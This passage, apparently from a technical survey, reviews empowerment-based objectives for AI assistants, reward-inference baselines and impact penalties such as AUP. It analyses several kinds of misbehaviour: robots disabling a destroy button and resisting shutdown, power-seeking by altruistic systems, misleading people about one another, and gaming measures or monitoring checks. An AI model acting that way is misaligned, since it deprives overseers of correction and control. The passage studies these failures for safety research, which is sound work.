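In one scenario, an enemy is about to shoot the player. Death would reduce the player's empowerment to zero, so the companion scores highest by shooting the enemy or stepping into the line of fire. Salge and Polani describe another scenario, in which the player walks down a narrow corridor. A companion that maximised only its own empowerment would stay behind because the corridor restricts its movement. With the transfer term, it follows the player.

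The companion also needs a model of how the player will behave. One version assumed the player was equally likely to take any action, including shooting the companion, so it avoided standing in front of the player. It became less inclined to flee once the designers had it assume the player would not kill it.

Unlike Asimov's ranked laws, this companion's objective is a weighted sum, so if transfer empowerment stays the same, the companion will give up one bit of the player's empowerment to gain more than 2.5 bits of its own. The evidence that it behaves well is also qualitative, since Guckelsberger and colleagues designed scenarios and checked whether the companion did what a companion should.

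### Helping without guessing the goal

Assistants more often try to work out what the person wants. Researchers model this as an assistance game, in which the assistant and the person share a reward function that only the person knows. The assistant infers it from the person's actions, but the inference can fail if there are many possible goals or if the person's real goal is not among those the assistant considers.

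Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, tested human empowerment as an alternative. They trained the assistant on the reward

R = R_original + c × E_human

where R_original covers anything unrelated to the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and c is a weight. In their first test, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person in a corner or at the centre of a grid. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see which cell the person wanted to reach. It estimated empowerment by sampling 1,000 possible futures and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct results. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials of each situation and averaged the number of steps over the successful ones:

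| Assistant | Corner: success | Corner: steps | Centre: success | Centre: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers the goal from every cell | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises human empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.80 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 4.10 | 100% | 1.91 |

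The assistants that inferred goals failed when they put a block on the cell the person wanted. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, and neither could make progress. The empowerment assistant never had this problem, but the person took longer to reach the goal with its help. When the list of goals is short and correct, inferring the goal works better.

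Estimating empowerment was too slow for tests with real people, so Du and colleagues replaced it with the variance of the final positions in ten random simulations. This proxy measures variety but doesn't subtract unpredictability. On the sheer ice described earlier, random moves spread an agent as widely as on a dry floor, so the variance is the same even though empowerment on the ice is zero. They note that the proxy assumes similar noise everywhere.

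They tested it in *Lunar Lander*, a game in which a player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot could override the player's commands but couldn't see the landing site. One simulated player chose a wrong action 30% of the time. Alone, it landed successfully in 11.6% of attempts. Its success rate was 8.5% with an ordinary copilot and 30.7% with one that also received the variance bonus.

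Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each type of copilot. They landed successfully in 17% of rounds with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one with the bonus, a significant difference. The copilot with the bonus made the spacecraft slower and steadier, but it kept the craft hovering when the bonus was weighted too heavily. Participants also rated their control higher with this copilot, at 4.7 against 3.6 out of 7, but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. The player and the copilot steered the same craft, so the bonus measured what the two could do together. The result is therefore weaker evidence about a reward for the person's own control.

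Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained an agent to maximise the number of states another agent can reach. In a deterministic world, this count ranks situations in the same order as empowerment. They tested the agent in three simulated environments where the other agent could succeed only with help, such as having a door opened or being protected from interference.

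### Rewarding the influence people use

These assistants measure everything a person could do, including things they would never choose. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use effective empowerment, which measures the influence of the person's actual behaviour. The assistant maximises the expected value of

I₀ + γI₁ + γ²I₂ + …

where I_t is the information that the person's action at step t carries about a random later state, as in Song and colleagues' measure. That state is ten steps ahead on average when γ is 0.9. The assistant can estimate I_t from observed behaviour, without working out what the person could do under other policies. Opening a door that the person never uses doesn't increase this measure.

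Myers and colleagues prove that effective empowerment can guarantee the person a certain amount of reward. If E is the person's total effective empowerment and J is their average reward across possible goals, then

√E ≤ (β/e) × J, or equivalently J ≥ (e/β) × √E

Here e is about 2.718, and β measures how consistently the person chooses better actions over worse ones. The theorem assumes that the person's choices follow this pattern, that their possible reward functions are uniformly distributed, and that some pair of policies gives every state a chance of occurring. It also requires γ to be close enough to 1.

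Because the theorem bounds the square of the average reward, the assistant has to quadruple effective empowerment to double the guaranteed reward. Raising this lower bound doesn't prove that the actual reward rises. The average covers all the goals a person might have, so an assistant can satisfy the theorem and still serve someone with an unusual goal poorly. Effective empowerment is also zero for a person who always takes the same action in each state, however much the assistant helps.

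Myers and colleagues estimate the measure in much the same way as Song and colleagues' EELMA. Neural networks score possible futures with and without the person's action, and the difference between the scores becomes the assistant's reward in ordinary reinforcement learning.

On the grid with movable blocks, this method and AvE reached similar final rewards when there were two blocks, although AvE learned faster. With more blocks, up to ten, the new method did much better, and AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The second test was *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The simulated person was a program trained to imitate recorded play. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens:

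| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

The new method earned between 21% and 40% more than a random assistant. Its advantage over AvE was larger because AvE did worse than random in all three kitchens. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant learned to wait for the person to put an onion in a pot and then add one itself. The method requires the assistant to observe the person's actions, and Myers and colleagues did not test it with real people.

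### Teaching a coding assistant when to stop

The next test used language models and real programmers. Coding assistants suggest text as a programmer types. A suggestion that is too long may include a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and remove. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make.

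The Empower method cuts an existing program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how likely the text after the cut is. It keeps the longest continuation whose combined probability is above 2^(−η), where the designer chooses η. The assistant then learns to write that continuation and stop. With η = 0.32, the threshold is 0.80. If the next four tokens (short pieces of text) have probabilities of 0.98, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.40, the combined probability of the first three is 0.89, and the fourth lowers it to 0.36, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

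Ellis and colleagues connect this rule to effective empowerment with the inequality

I(next token; later text) ≤ H(next token)

A token that is easy to predict has low entropy, so it can't carry much information about the rest of the program. The programmer therefore gives up little influence when the assistant writes it. But the inequality doesn't show that the programmer gains influence where the assistant stops, because a token that is hard to predict, such as a variable name, may make no difference to what the program does.

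The training data consisted of 4,138 competition problems, each with a solution attempted by the language model Gemma-3-27B-it rather than a person. In the first test, Gemma also simulated the programmer, who could accept or reject each suggestion before adding up to ten tokens. Ellis and colleagues report that Empower raised the simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% compared with an assistant trained on ordinary continuations.

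They then recruited 18 people to solve Python problems with two assistants for 15 minutes each. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which. The comparison assistant was the same language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without the extra training and with a limit of 20 tokens per suggestion.

| Result | Empower | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
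| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Participants preferred Empower by 14 to 4 (p = 0.015). They also rated its suggestions more relevant by 11 to 7, but this could easily be chance. On these averages, each person accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other assistant, so Empower's acceptance rate was higher because it made fewer suggestions.

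The study shows that people liked an assistant that interrupted less, but it doesn't show that the assistant gave them more influence over their programs. Shorter suggestions alone may explain part of the effect, since the participants didn't try an assistant trained on short continuations of fixed length. The simulated test did include such assistants, and Empower solved more problems than they did. For the study with people, Ellis and colleagues set η to 4, which lowers the threshold from 0.80 to 0.06, so this assistant was much less cautious than the one in the simulation.

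### Counting the goals a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham object that a channel's capacity doesn't show whether a person can attain goals. They proposed a different measure of power in 2025 and revised the theory in August 2026, in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. It starts from a large set of possible goals, each of which is a set of states the person might want to be in. The person's capability for a goal is 1 if they have already attained it. Otherwise, it is

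C(s, g) = γ_h × expected C(next state, g)

This is the probability that the person will attain goal g, discounted by γ_h for each step of delay. Individual power combines these capabilities:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The sum runs over all possible goals, and ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which makes reliable goals count for more. Suppose a person can choose any of four goals and be certain of attaining it. Now suppose instead that they can choose between two coin flips, each of which decides between two goals, so that they can give any of the four goals a probability of one half. The table compares these cases at ζ = 2, leaving out discounting and goals already attained:

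| Situation | Sum | Individual power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four goals, each certain if chosen | 4 × 1² = 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Two coin flips, with four goals at ½ each | 4 × (½)² = 1 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Four goals at ¼ each, whatever the person does | 4 × (¼)² = ¼ | −2 bits | 0 bits |

Empowerment is one bit for the coin flips because the person controls which coin decides. The outcome has two bits of variety and one bit of unpredictability, so empowerment is 2 − 1 = 1. Individual power subtracts the unpredictability a second time, which here gives 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. The negative value in the last row is possible in the 2025 version. The revised theory requires every state to belong to at least one goal, so the person has always attained something and power can't fall below zero.

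Heitzig and Potham derive the formula for I from axioms. They assume that if two situations give the same capability for one goal, that capability can't affect which situation gives more power, so the measure must add up a separate contribution from each goal. They also assume that making an already reliable goal more reliable is worth more than the same gain for an unreliable goal, so each contribution must curve upwards. If delaying every goal equally never changes which situation ranks higher, the curve must be a power, C^ζ. Power over two unrelated parts of life should also add up, which requires a logarithm. For example, a person with four certain goals at work and eight at home has 2 bits of power at work and 3 at home, and the 32 combinations they can attain give the total of 5 bits.

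The axioms allow many formulas for C, and Heitzig and Potham say they picked the simplest. They suggest ζ = 2 partly because it makes the possible values symmetric in the 2025 version, running from −log₂ k to log₂ k for k goals.

This measure requires a more detailed model of people than empowerment does, because the AI system must predict how a person would behave under each possible goal, including their mistakes, habits and expectations of others. But it also accounts for human limits. Suppose a person choosing from k options picks the one they want with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), with β = 2. At ζ = 2, a menu of two options gives 0.63 bits of power, six gives 1.09 and 20 gives 0.65. A robot maximising individual power would therefore offer about six options, whereas one maximising channel capacity would offer as many as possible.

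The same reasoning can lead the robot to ask for confirmation. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and discounts each step by a factor of 0.99. If the robot obeys at once, the person's capability to get what they want is 0.89. If it asks for one confirmation and starts again when the answers differ, the capability rises to 0.964. A second confirmation lowers it to 0.958 because of the delay.

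The robot also gains from making its behaviour predictable. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), the robot models a person as expecting the worst action it hasn't ruled out. The robot makes a button useful to that person by labelling it and committing to what the button does. Heitzig and Potham chose this assumption to give the robot a reason to make commitments, not because they think people are so pessimistic.

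### Dividing power among several people

An assistant that serves one person can take options away from someone else, as *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows. Heitzig and Potham therefore combine the individual power of everyone affected:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over people, and ξ (xi) sets how much weight the measure gives to those with the least power. With ξ = 1, P is 1 if two people have two bits each, 0.68 if one has three bits and the other has one, and −0.09 if one has four and the other none. The total is four bits in all three cases, but the robot prefers the equal split.

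The formula also limits trade-offs between people. With ξ = 1, if two people have one bit each, no gain for one can make up for reducing the other to zero. This protection weakens as the number of people grows, because two others who start with one bit each can outweigh the loss if both rise above two bits. Raising ξ to 2 strengthens the protection, since it then takes at least four others to outweigh the same loss.

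The robot then combines P over time and over uncertain outcomes, again giving more weight to bad cases than to good ones. It chooses its actions by soft maximisation, which makes better actions more likely but not certain. The probability of an action is proportional to 2^(β_r Q), where Q is the action's long-term value in bits. With β_r = 1, an action worth one bit more is twice as likely, and with β_r = 5 it is 32 times as likely. Heitzig and Potham keep β_r finite because the measure or the robot's model may be wrong, and a robot that always took the top-scoring action would exploit such errors fully.

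Their 2025 experiment closely resembles the example of the robot and the key. A locked door separates a simulated person from part of a small grid, and only the robot can fetch the key. The person wants to reach a square behind the door, but the robot doesn't know this and treats every open cell as a possible goal. The robot first learned how the person would act under each goal, then learned its own policy with ζ = 2, ξ = 1 and β_r = 5.

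Heitzig and Potham trained the robot five times from different random starting points. Each time, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside so the person could pass, without a separate reward for any of these steps. A robot rewarded for its own options would have no reason to step aside.

The experiment involves only one person, so it cannot test whether the theory's protection for the least powerful works. Heitzig and Potham also did not compare their measure with empowerment in this grid, where a reward for the number of cells the person can reach would probably have led to the same behaviour.

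## Whether empowering humans removes the conflict

In Heitzig and Potham's experiment, the robot fetched the key for the person and then got out of the way. A designer might conclude that rewarding options no longer conflicts with penalising them, because the options belong to the person and the robot has no interest in collecting any for itself. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. An agent rewarded for human options has no reason to gain power itself.
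2. The measure of human options tracks what people can do.
3. Helping one person doesn't take options away from anyone else.
4. The agent therefore needs no penalty on its own gains.

### Whether the agent would seek power for itself

The broadest case for human empowerment is Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). Cannell argues that human values are complicated and likely to change, so an AI system that locked in a mistaken version of them could do lasting harm. But nearly everyone would want more health, wealth and knowledge, whatever they used them for. An AI system could therefore serve people by increasing their options, without a detailed model of their values.

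Cannell also argues that such a system would be about as easy to build as a selfish one. He says at least one of four claims must be true: advanced agents don't converge on seeking power, approximating empowerment isn't useful to them, they won't model themselves and others, or a selfish and an altruistic system differ only in whose empowerment they maximise. He finds the first three implausible. Both systems would need the same world model and the same way of estimating empowerment, and the designer would change only whose predicted situation goes into the estimate.

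An agent's own actions are easier to identify than a person's. Cannell argues that this doesn't necessarily favour the selfish system, because someone could unplug an advanced agent, so it would also have to find itself in its model of the world.

But Cannell thinks an altruistic system would also seek power for itself at first. He expects the early plans of selfish and altruistic systems to look very similar and to diverge later, at a time that depends on how far ahead the systems plan.

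A far-sighted robot can gather abilities for itself as a means of helping a person, even if its reward has no term for those abilities. Suppose a robot can give a person one extra bit of empowerment on every step from now on, or spend ten steps improving itself and then give the person two extra bits on every step. With discount factor γ, helping at once is worth 1/(1 − γ) bits in total, and improving itself first is worth 2γ¹⁰/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 these are about 10 and 7, so the robot helps at once. At γ = 0.99 they are about 100 and 181, so it improves itself first.

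Cannell calls this probably bad news, because people could not tell the two systems apart by what they say or do. He suggests examining the system's internal workings, or testing it in a simulated world where the difference would show earlier. Both suggestions imply that an observer who sees an AI system gaining power can't assume it is doing so for altruistic reasons.

### When people want to give options up

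Several replies to Cannell's essay concern people who don't want more options. One commenter worried that a system maximising his empowerment would have him accumulate resources and never spend them. Another noted that tourists on a deep-sea submarine and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree give up options on purpose. The same commenter also cited Du and colleagues' copilot, which kept the spacecraft hovering when its empowerment bonus was too large.

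Cannell accepts that empowerment covers only the long-term part of what people want, which is why his title includes "almost". He would add a learned model of people's short-term preferences, which he expects to be easier to build than a model of everything they value. He thinks the copilot's game was too short, and that a system that planned far enough ahead would land the craft if it had limited fuel and a long mission to complete.

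This answers only part of the objection. Fuel would give the copilot a reason to land, but it would choose whichever site left the most options, and the player may want a different one. A learned model of preferences could correct that, but it would require the inference about goals that the design was supposed to avoid. The designer would also have to decide where the short term ends, because the system ignores the person's future if the cutoff is too early and stops them from using anything up if it is too late.

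In another reply, a commenter asked what would stop the system from making people more power-hungry, since people who want resources more will acquire more of them. Cannell answers that a system more capable than people would do better to generate the wealth itself. He concedes that people's minds might eventually limit their empowerment and that the system would then try to alter those minds, though he expects such changes to be in people's long-term interest.

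A commenter called JenniferRM raised the hardest case, a person who wants to die after 500 years of life. Cannell predicts that a system maximising this person's empowerment would never favour their giving up, and argues that the same is true of any well-aligned system. JenniferRM objects that if people have to overpower the system or negotiate with it to get something they might validly want, they still need an AI they can correct. The same disagreement arises in less extreme cases, because the system would also resist a small, deliberate reduction in someone's options.

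### A pause button and a destroy button

One option people may want to give up is the robot itself. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham model a person who has y bits of individual power while the robot is helping and x bits when it is not. The robot can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. Enabling the pause button gives the person one more bit, because they can then choose whether the robot runs, and enabling the destroy button gives them another. The robot expects the person to pause it with probability p at each step and to destroy it with probability q.

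Write d for y − x, the number of bits that the robot's help is worth. When x and y are large, Heitzig and Potham find that the robot prefers an enabled pause button to no buttons if

p × γ × d < 1

The pause button is worth one bit, and the left side is roughly the power the person can expect to lose by using it. With d = 10 and γ = 0.99, the robot enables the pause button if the chance of a pause is below about 10% per step. Destruction is permanent, so the loss of power continues on every later step. If p is 5%, the robot enables the destroy button only if q is below about 0.1%. Heitzig and Potham conclude that for most settings, the robot would enable the pause button and disable the destroy button.

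A more helpful robot is harder to pause. If its help is worth 50 bits instead of 10, the limit on p falls from about 10% to 2%. A large d also means that people have come to depend on the robot, which is when they may most need to stop it.

The published condition also appears too generous for the objective that Heitzig and Potham define. Their objective gives y bits the value −2^(−ξηy), where ξ sets its aversion to inequality between people and η its aversion to inequality over time. The proof uses −y^(−ξη) instead. With ξ and η both equal to 1, the objective as defined leads to a stricter condition:

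p × γ × (2^d − 1) < 1

At d = 10, the robot would then allow the pause button only if the chance of a pause were below about 0.1% per step. At d = 2 the limit is about a third, so a robot that helps only a little would usually allow a pause. The two conditions agree when ξη is close to zero, but under the theory, protecting the least powerful people requires larger values.

In the model, destroying the robot is one of the person's possible goals, so disabling the button takes an option away from the person. The robot disables it despite this loss because the model assumes that the robot is helping. If the model is wrong and the robot is doing damage, the same calculation will lead it to keep itself running.

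Heitzig and Potham also expect the robot to protect its own existence and functioning, and suggest that it might gain more power than the people it empowers. For example, if it does research and shares the results, only the robot may understand some of them. They offer this as a hypothesis, without a formal analysis, and consider it debatable whether such a gain is a problem when people also become more powerful. The answer depends on whether the robot's objective is right. AUP penalises the robot's gains in power in case its objective is wrong, and an objective that rewards human options can also be wrong.

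### A board of useless switches

Rewarding a robot for increasing people's options helps them only if the measure it maximises reflects what they can do. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig construct a case in which empowerment does not reflect this. A person has one of four goals and three steps to act. The robot can open the routes to the goals, or it can block them and activate a board of seven switches that control nothing else.

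With the board active, the person can flip one switch or none on each step. That gives them eight options on each of three steps, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories and the person's empowerment is nine bits. With the routes open, they can reach any of the four goals on any of the three steps, or never reach one, which gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises human empowerment will therefore activate the board, even though the person can then attain none of their goals.

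These figures count whole histories, whereas the original definition of empowerment counts only final states, but the ranking is the same either way. In three steps, the person can leave the switches in 64 arrangements (six bits), but can end up in only five places if the routes are open (2.32 bits). Adding switches or steps widens the gap without limit.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues explain that human goals are few and coarse compared with the ways the world can vary. People care whether a room is clean, not where each speck of dust lies. A designer could exclude the switches from the state that the person is supposed to influence, as with the notebook that recorded an agent's actions. But the designer would then have to know what people care about.

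Effective empowerment, which measures the influence of people's actual behaviour, handles the switches better but has a different weakness. A person pursuing one of the four goals has no use for the board and leaves it alone, so the board scores zero.

### An interface that delivers the wrong thing

Suppose a person has one of two goals and a button for each. The interface delivers the chosen goal 90% of the time and otherwise fails in the same way for both. Someone who sees only the results learns an average of 0.9 bits about the person's goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call this quantity goal revelation.

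Suppose we swap the wires so that each button delivers the other goal, and the person keeps pressing the same buttons. The results still carry 0.9 bits of information about the person's goal, but the person never attains it.

| Situation | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board of useless switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| Open routes to four goals | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 100% |
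| Two buttons, wired correctly | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits | 90% |
| Two buttons, wires swapped | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits | 0% |

The swap doesn't change a measure of how much information passes from actions to results, whether the measure uses the person's potential or actual behaviour. Empowerment is still right in one sense, because a person who noticed the swap could press the other button and succeed 90% of the time. Individual power, Heitzig and Potham's measure of the goals a person could reliably attain, depends on whether the robot's model predicts that the person will notice the swap.

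Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the measures form a chain:

B ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from actual actions ≤ empowerment

B is a guaranteed minimum for the other measures, calculated from individual power. It is 0.53 bits for the correctly wired buttons and zero for the swapped ones. Raising individual power therefore raises this minimum, but raising the other measures guarantees nothing about attainment. The proof assumes that all goals are equally likely and that no history attains more than one.

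To see how often the measures disagree in ordinary cases, the researchers simulated 1,000 environments with 50 situations each. In each situation, the person had eight actions, which led to five outcomes with random probabilities. The same situation was best by both empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8% of environments, and by both goal revelation and B in 41.8%.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare these rates to a coin flip, but two unrelated measures would agree on the best of 50 situations only 2% of the time. The disagreements were also usually small, and the situation with the highest B was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. However, the simulation left out both kinds of failure, since every outcome was a possible goal and nobody had swapped the wires. Either failure could reduce the agreement to zero.

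The researchers also derive a check that an operator could run on a deployed system's records. It uses the fraction of attempts in which people got what they were pursuing and the average number of possible goals that each attempt satisfied, intended or not. If there are eight possible goals, people succeed 90% of the time and each attempt satisfies one goal on average, then goal revelation is at least 2.25 bits out of a possible three. The operator also has to confirm that people succeed more often than chance, because a system that reliably thwarted them would reveal their goals too. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the check only for monitoring, because a system rewarded based on this measurement would corrupt it.

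### Goals and menus

Individual power avoids the problems with the switches and the swapped wires, but it depends on the designer's list of goals. Suppose the list contains 100 goals about how a room is lit and one about leaving it. If the person can attain all of them with certainty, their individual power is log₂ 101, or 6.66 bits. Locking the door makes the goal of leaving unattainable, but reduces their power by only 0.014 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot could exploit the choice of goals, and they don't claim that any of their three measures is a safe objective by itself.

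Individual power also depends on the robot's model of how well people choose. Heitzig and Potham derive the number of options, k, that gives an error-prone person the most power:

k ≈ (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

β is how accurately the person chooses, and ζ sets how much the measure favours reliable goals. With ζ = 2, increasing β from 2 to 3 raises the best number from about six, as in the earlier example, to 19.

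An error in the robot's estimate of β can leave the person worse off. If the estimate is 3 but the true value is 2, the robot offers 19 options. The person then gets what they want 29% of the time instead of 60%, and their individual power is 0.69 bits instead of 1.09.

The robot can also raise the measure by changing people. Heitzig and Potham point out that the robot has a reason to bring about situations in which people choose better, perhaps by giving them clearer information and more time. But they also expect the robot to mislead people about one another when accurate beliefs would leave everyone worse off. For example, it might tell each of two neighbours that the other intends to share a well fairly, when neither would share if they knew the other's real plans. Heitzig and Potham suggest a further penalty on the difference between what people believe about each other and what the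 robot expects them to do.

### What happens to bystanders

Even an accurate measure of one person's options leaves out everyone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang and colleagues placed three simulated agents (an assistant, the user it served, and a bystander) in 5 × 5 grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each earned a point for reaching their own goal square, which then moved.

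The researchers trained some assistants to maximise the user's effective empowerment over three steps and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither reward included the bystander. After training, they compared the bystander's effective empowerment with its value beside an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often it was lower, in 100 random layouts for each type of assistant:

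| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives gave significantly different rates only for the two most capable types of assistant. The 96% comes from assistants that inferred the user's goal, and the rates for empowerment range from 27% to 56%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise. The empowerment assistants had less reason to interfere because the calculation of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

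Greater capability therefore didn't always make things worse for the bystander. Yang and colleagues think an assistant that can move any box is less likely to get in the bystander's way by accident because it has more ways to help the user.

The rates don't measure how much the bystanders lost. The study counts any reduction, so an assistant equally likely to help or hinder the bystander would score 50%. The researchers also watched recordings from the layouts with the greatest losses. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another built a narrow passage and stood in it.

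In a third case, the bystander started in a corner behind a box. The user's goal never appeared in that corner, so the assistant had no reason to move the box. This counts as a loss for the bystander because the baseline is an assistant acting at random, which would sometimes have freed the bystander. Under AUP's baseline of doing nothing, the assistant would count as having changed nothing. Whether it took options away or only failed to provide them therefore depends on the baseline.

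Yang and colleagues then tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 of the 110 layouts they used, an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. That proportion is much higher than in the main test, so the layouts or the criterion must have differed. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward.

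A sum still allows the assistant to sacrifice one person for another. Suppose the user and the bystander have two bits of empowerment each, and the assistant can raise the user to four bits by reducing the bystander to one. The assistant does so because the sum rises from four to five. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula for combining people's power, with ξ = 1, the total falls from 1 to 0.83, so their robot would refuse. They also expect it to be reluctant to give anyone the means to harm others, which would include a key that lets one person lock another in.

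This protection covers only the people the robot models, and Yang and colleagues doubt that an assistant could know what every bystander can do. An assistant that weighs everyone it affects will also sometimes decline to help its user.

### Penalising an agent that hands things over

Since a robot that empowers people may still gather power to do so, a designer might want to keep AUP as a safeguard. But a penalty on every change in the robot's abilities also discourages it from giving things away.

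Suppose the robot has four options. Fetching a tool raises this to eight, and handing the tool to a person reduces it to four again. Use one auxiliary function for each option and set λ to 1. Under AUP's stepwise rule, the penalty for fetching the tool is (8 − 4)/4 = 1. Handing it over is a loss of four options out of eight, for a further penalty of 0.5. The robot therefore incurs a total penalty of 1.5 if it hands the tool over and only 1 if it keeps it. The table compares this with other rules:

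| What the designer penalises | Fetches the tool and hands it over | Fetches the tool and keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Every change, scaled by the robot's current options | 1.5 | 1 |
| Every change, always scaled by the original four options | 2 | 1 |
| Only losses, scaled by the robot's current options | 0.5 | 0 |
| Only gains, scaled by the robot's current options | 1 | 1 |
| Only what the robot has gained by the end of the task | 0 | 1 |

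The penalty alone doesn't make the robot fetch a tool just to keep it, because that has a penalty of 1 and no reward. The problem arises once the robot has a tool, perhaps because it needed it for its own work. If the tool gives the person one extra bit and the designer rewards each bit with β, the robot hands the tool over only if β exceeds 0.5, and makes a special trip for it only if β exceeds 1.5. Always dividing by the original four options, which limits growth through small steps, raises these thresholds to 1 and 2.

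Penalising only what the robot retains removes this obstacle. A robot that hands the tool over ends with its original four options and incurs no penalty. Throwing the tool away would avoid the penalty too, but handing it over also earns the reward for the person's extra bit. The robot would still be penalised if it gave the tool to someone who will always return it on request, because its attainable utilities would remain high.

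However, a robot penalised only at the end can hold any amount of power in the meantime, and could use it to prevent anyone from ending the task. The designer could instead penalise the robot on each step for the options it holds beyond the original four. If the penalty for doubling its options is 0.1 per step, the robot loses 0.3 for holding the tool for three steps and 5 for holding it for 50. The robot then has a reason to return things promptly.

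Some gains can't be handed over. Suppose the robot does research that raises its own options from four to 16 and, once it shares the results, raises a person's options from four to eight. With β = 1, the robot gets a reward of 1 for the person's gain and a penalty of 3λ for the gain it keeps, so it won't do the research if λ is above one third. The drive and the penalty therefore still conflict when the robot must gain lasting abilities to help people.

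### Penalising losses to people

The alternative is to apply the penalty to people's attainable utility instead of the robot's. Turner has proposed a condition of this kind called non-obstruction. An AI system meets it if switching the system on leaves people at least as able to achieve each of a range of goals as they would have been with the system off. As a penalty, this could be written

Σ max(V_i(off) − V_i(on), 0)

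where V_i is how well a person could achieve goal i. Handing over a tool doesn't reduce any of these values, so the robot incurs no penalty for it. Keeping a spare tool doesn't either, but keeping one that the person would otherwise have used does.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a related rule based on people's total power instead of their separate goals. The robot would assist its current user, but could take only actions that aren't expected to reduce the total power of everyone affected in the long run. If a robot takes away the four goals a person could attain and makes five others attainable instead, the person's power rises from 2 bits to 2.32, so the rule permits it. Non-obstruction forbids it, since the person can no longer attain the original four.

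The two rules also use different baselines. Heitzig and Potham compare the future with people's present power, and warn that this may leave the robot with no permissible action. If a flood is about to destroy a town, for instance, people will have less power than they do now whatever the robot does. Non-obstruction compares the future with what would have happened without the robot, so the robot can still help evacuate people.

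Neither rule penalises power that the robot gains but doesn't use against anyone. If it disables its off-switch and continues to help, people lose only the ability to achieve goals that require it to be off, and a designer may have omitted those goals from the list. Unlike AUP, both rules also require the robot to predict its own later behaviour.

A penalty on losses to people relies on the same model of people as the reward for empowering them. If the model wrongly implies that nobody needs the storeroom, the robot gets no reward for keeping it open and no penalty for blocking it. A penalty on the robot's own retained power doesn't use that model, so it can still limit the damage when the model is wrong.

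Heitzig and Potham describe a way to build some of this caution into the human measure. The designer makes the robot plan as if, at some small rate, it will break down or become corrupted and start minimising human power. They propose this to keep people from depending on the robot too much, but it would also give the robot a reason to limit its own power. Suppose a new ability would let the robot give people one extra bit while it works properly, but take away ten bits if it became corrupted. Counting bits alone, the robot should acquire the ability only if it expects to be corrupted less than one eleventh of the time. The designer has to choose the rate of corruption, and setting it to zero removes this reason for restraint.
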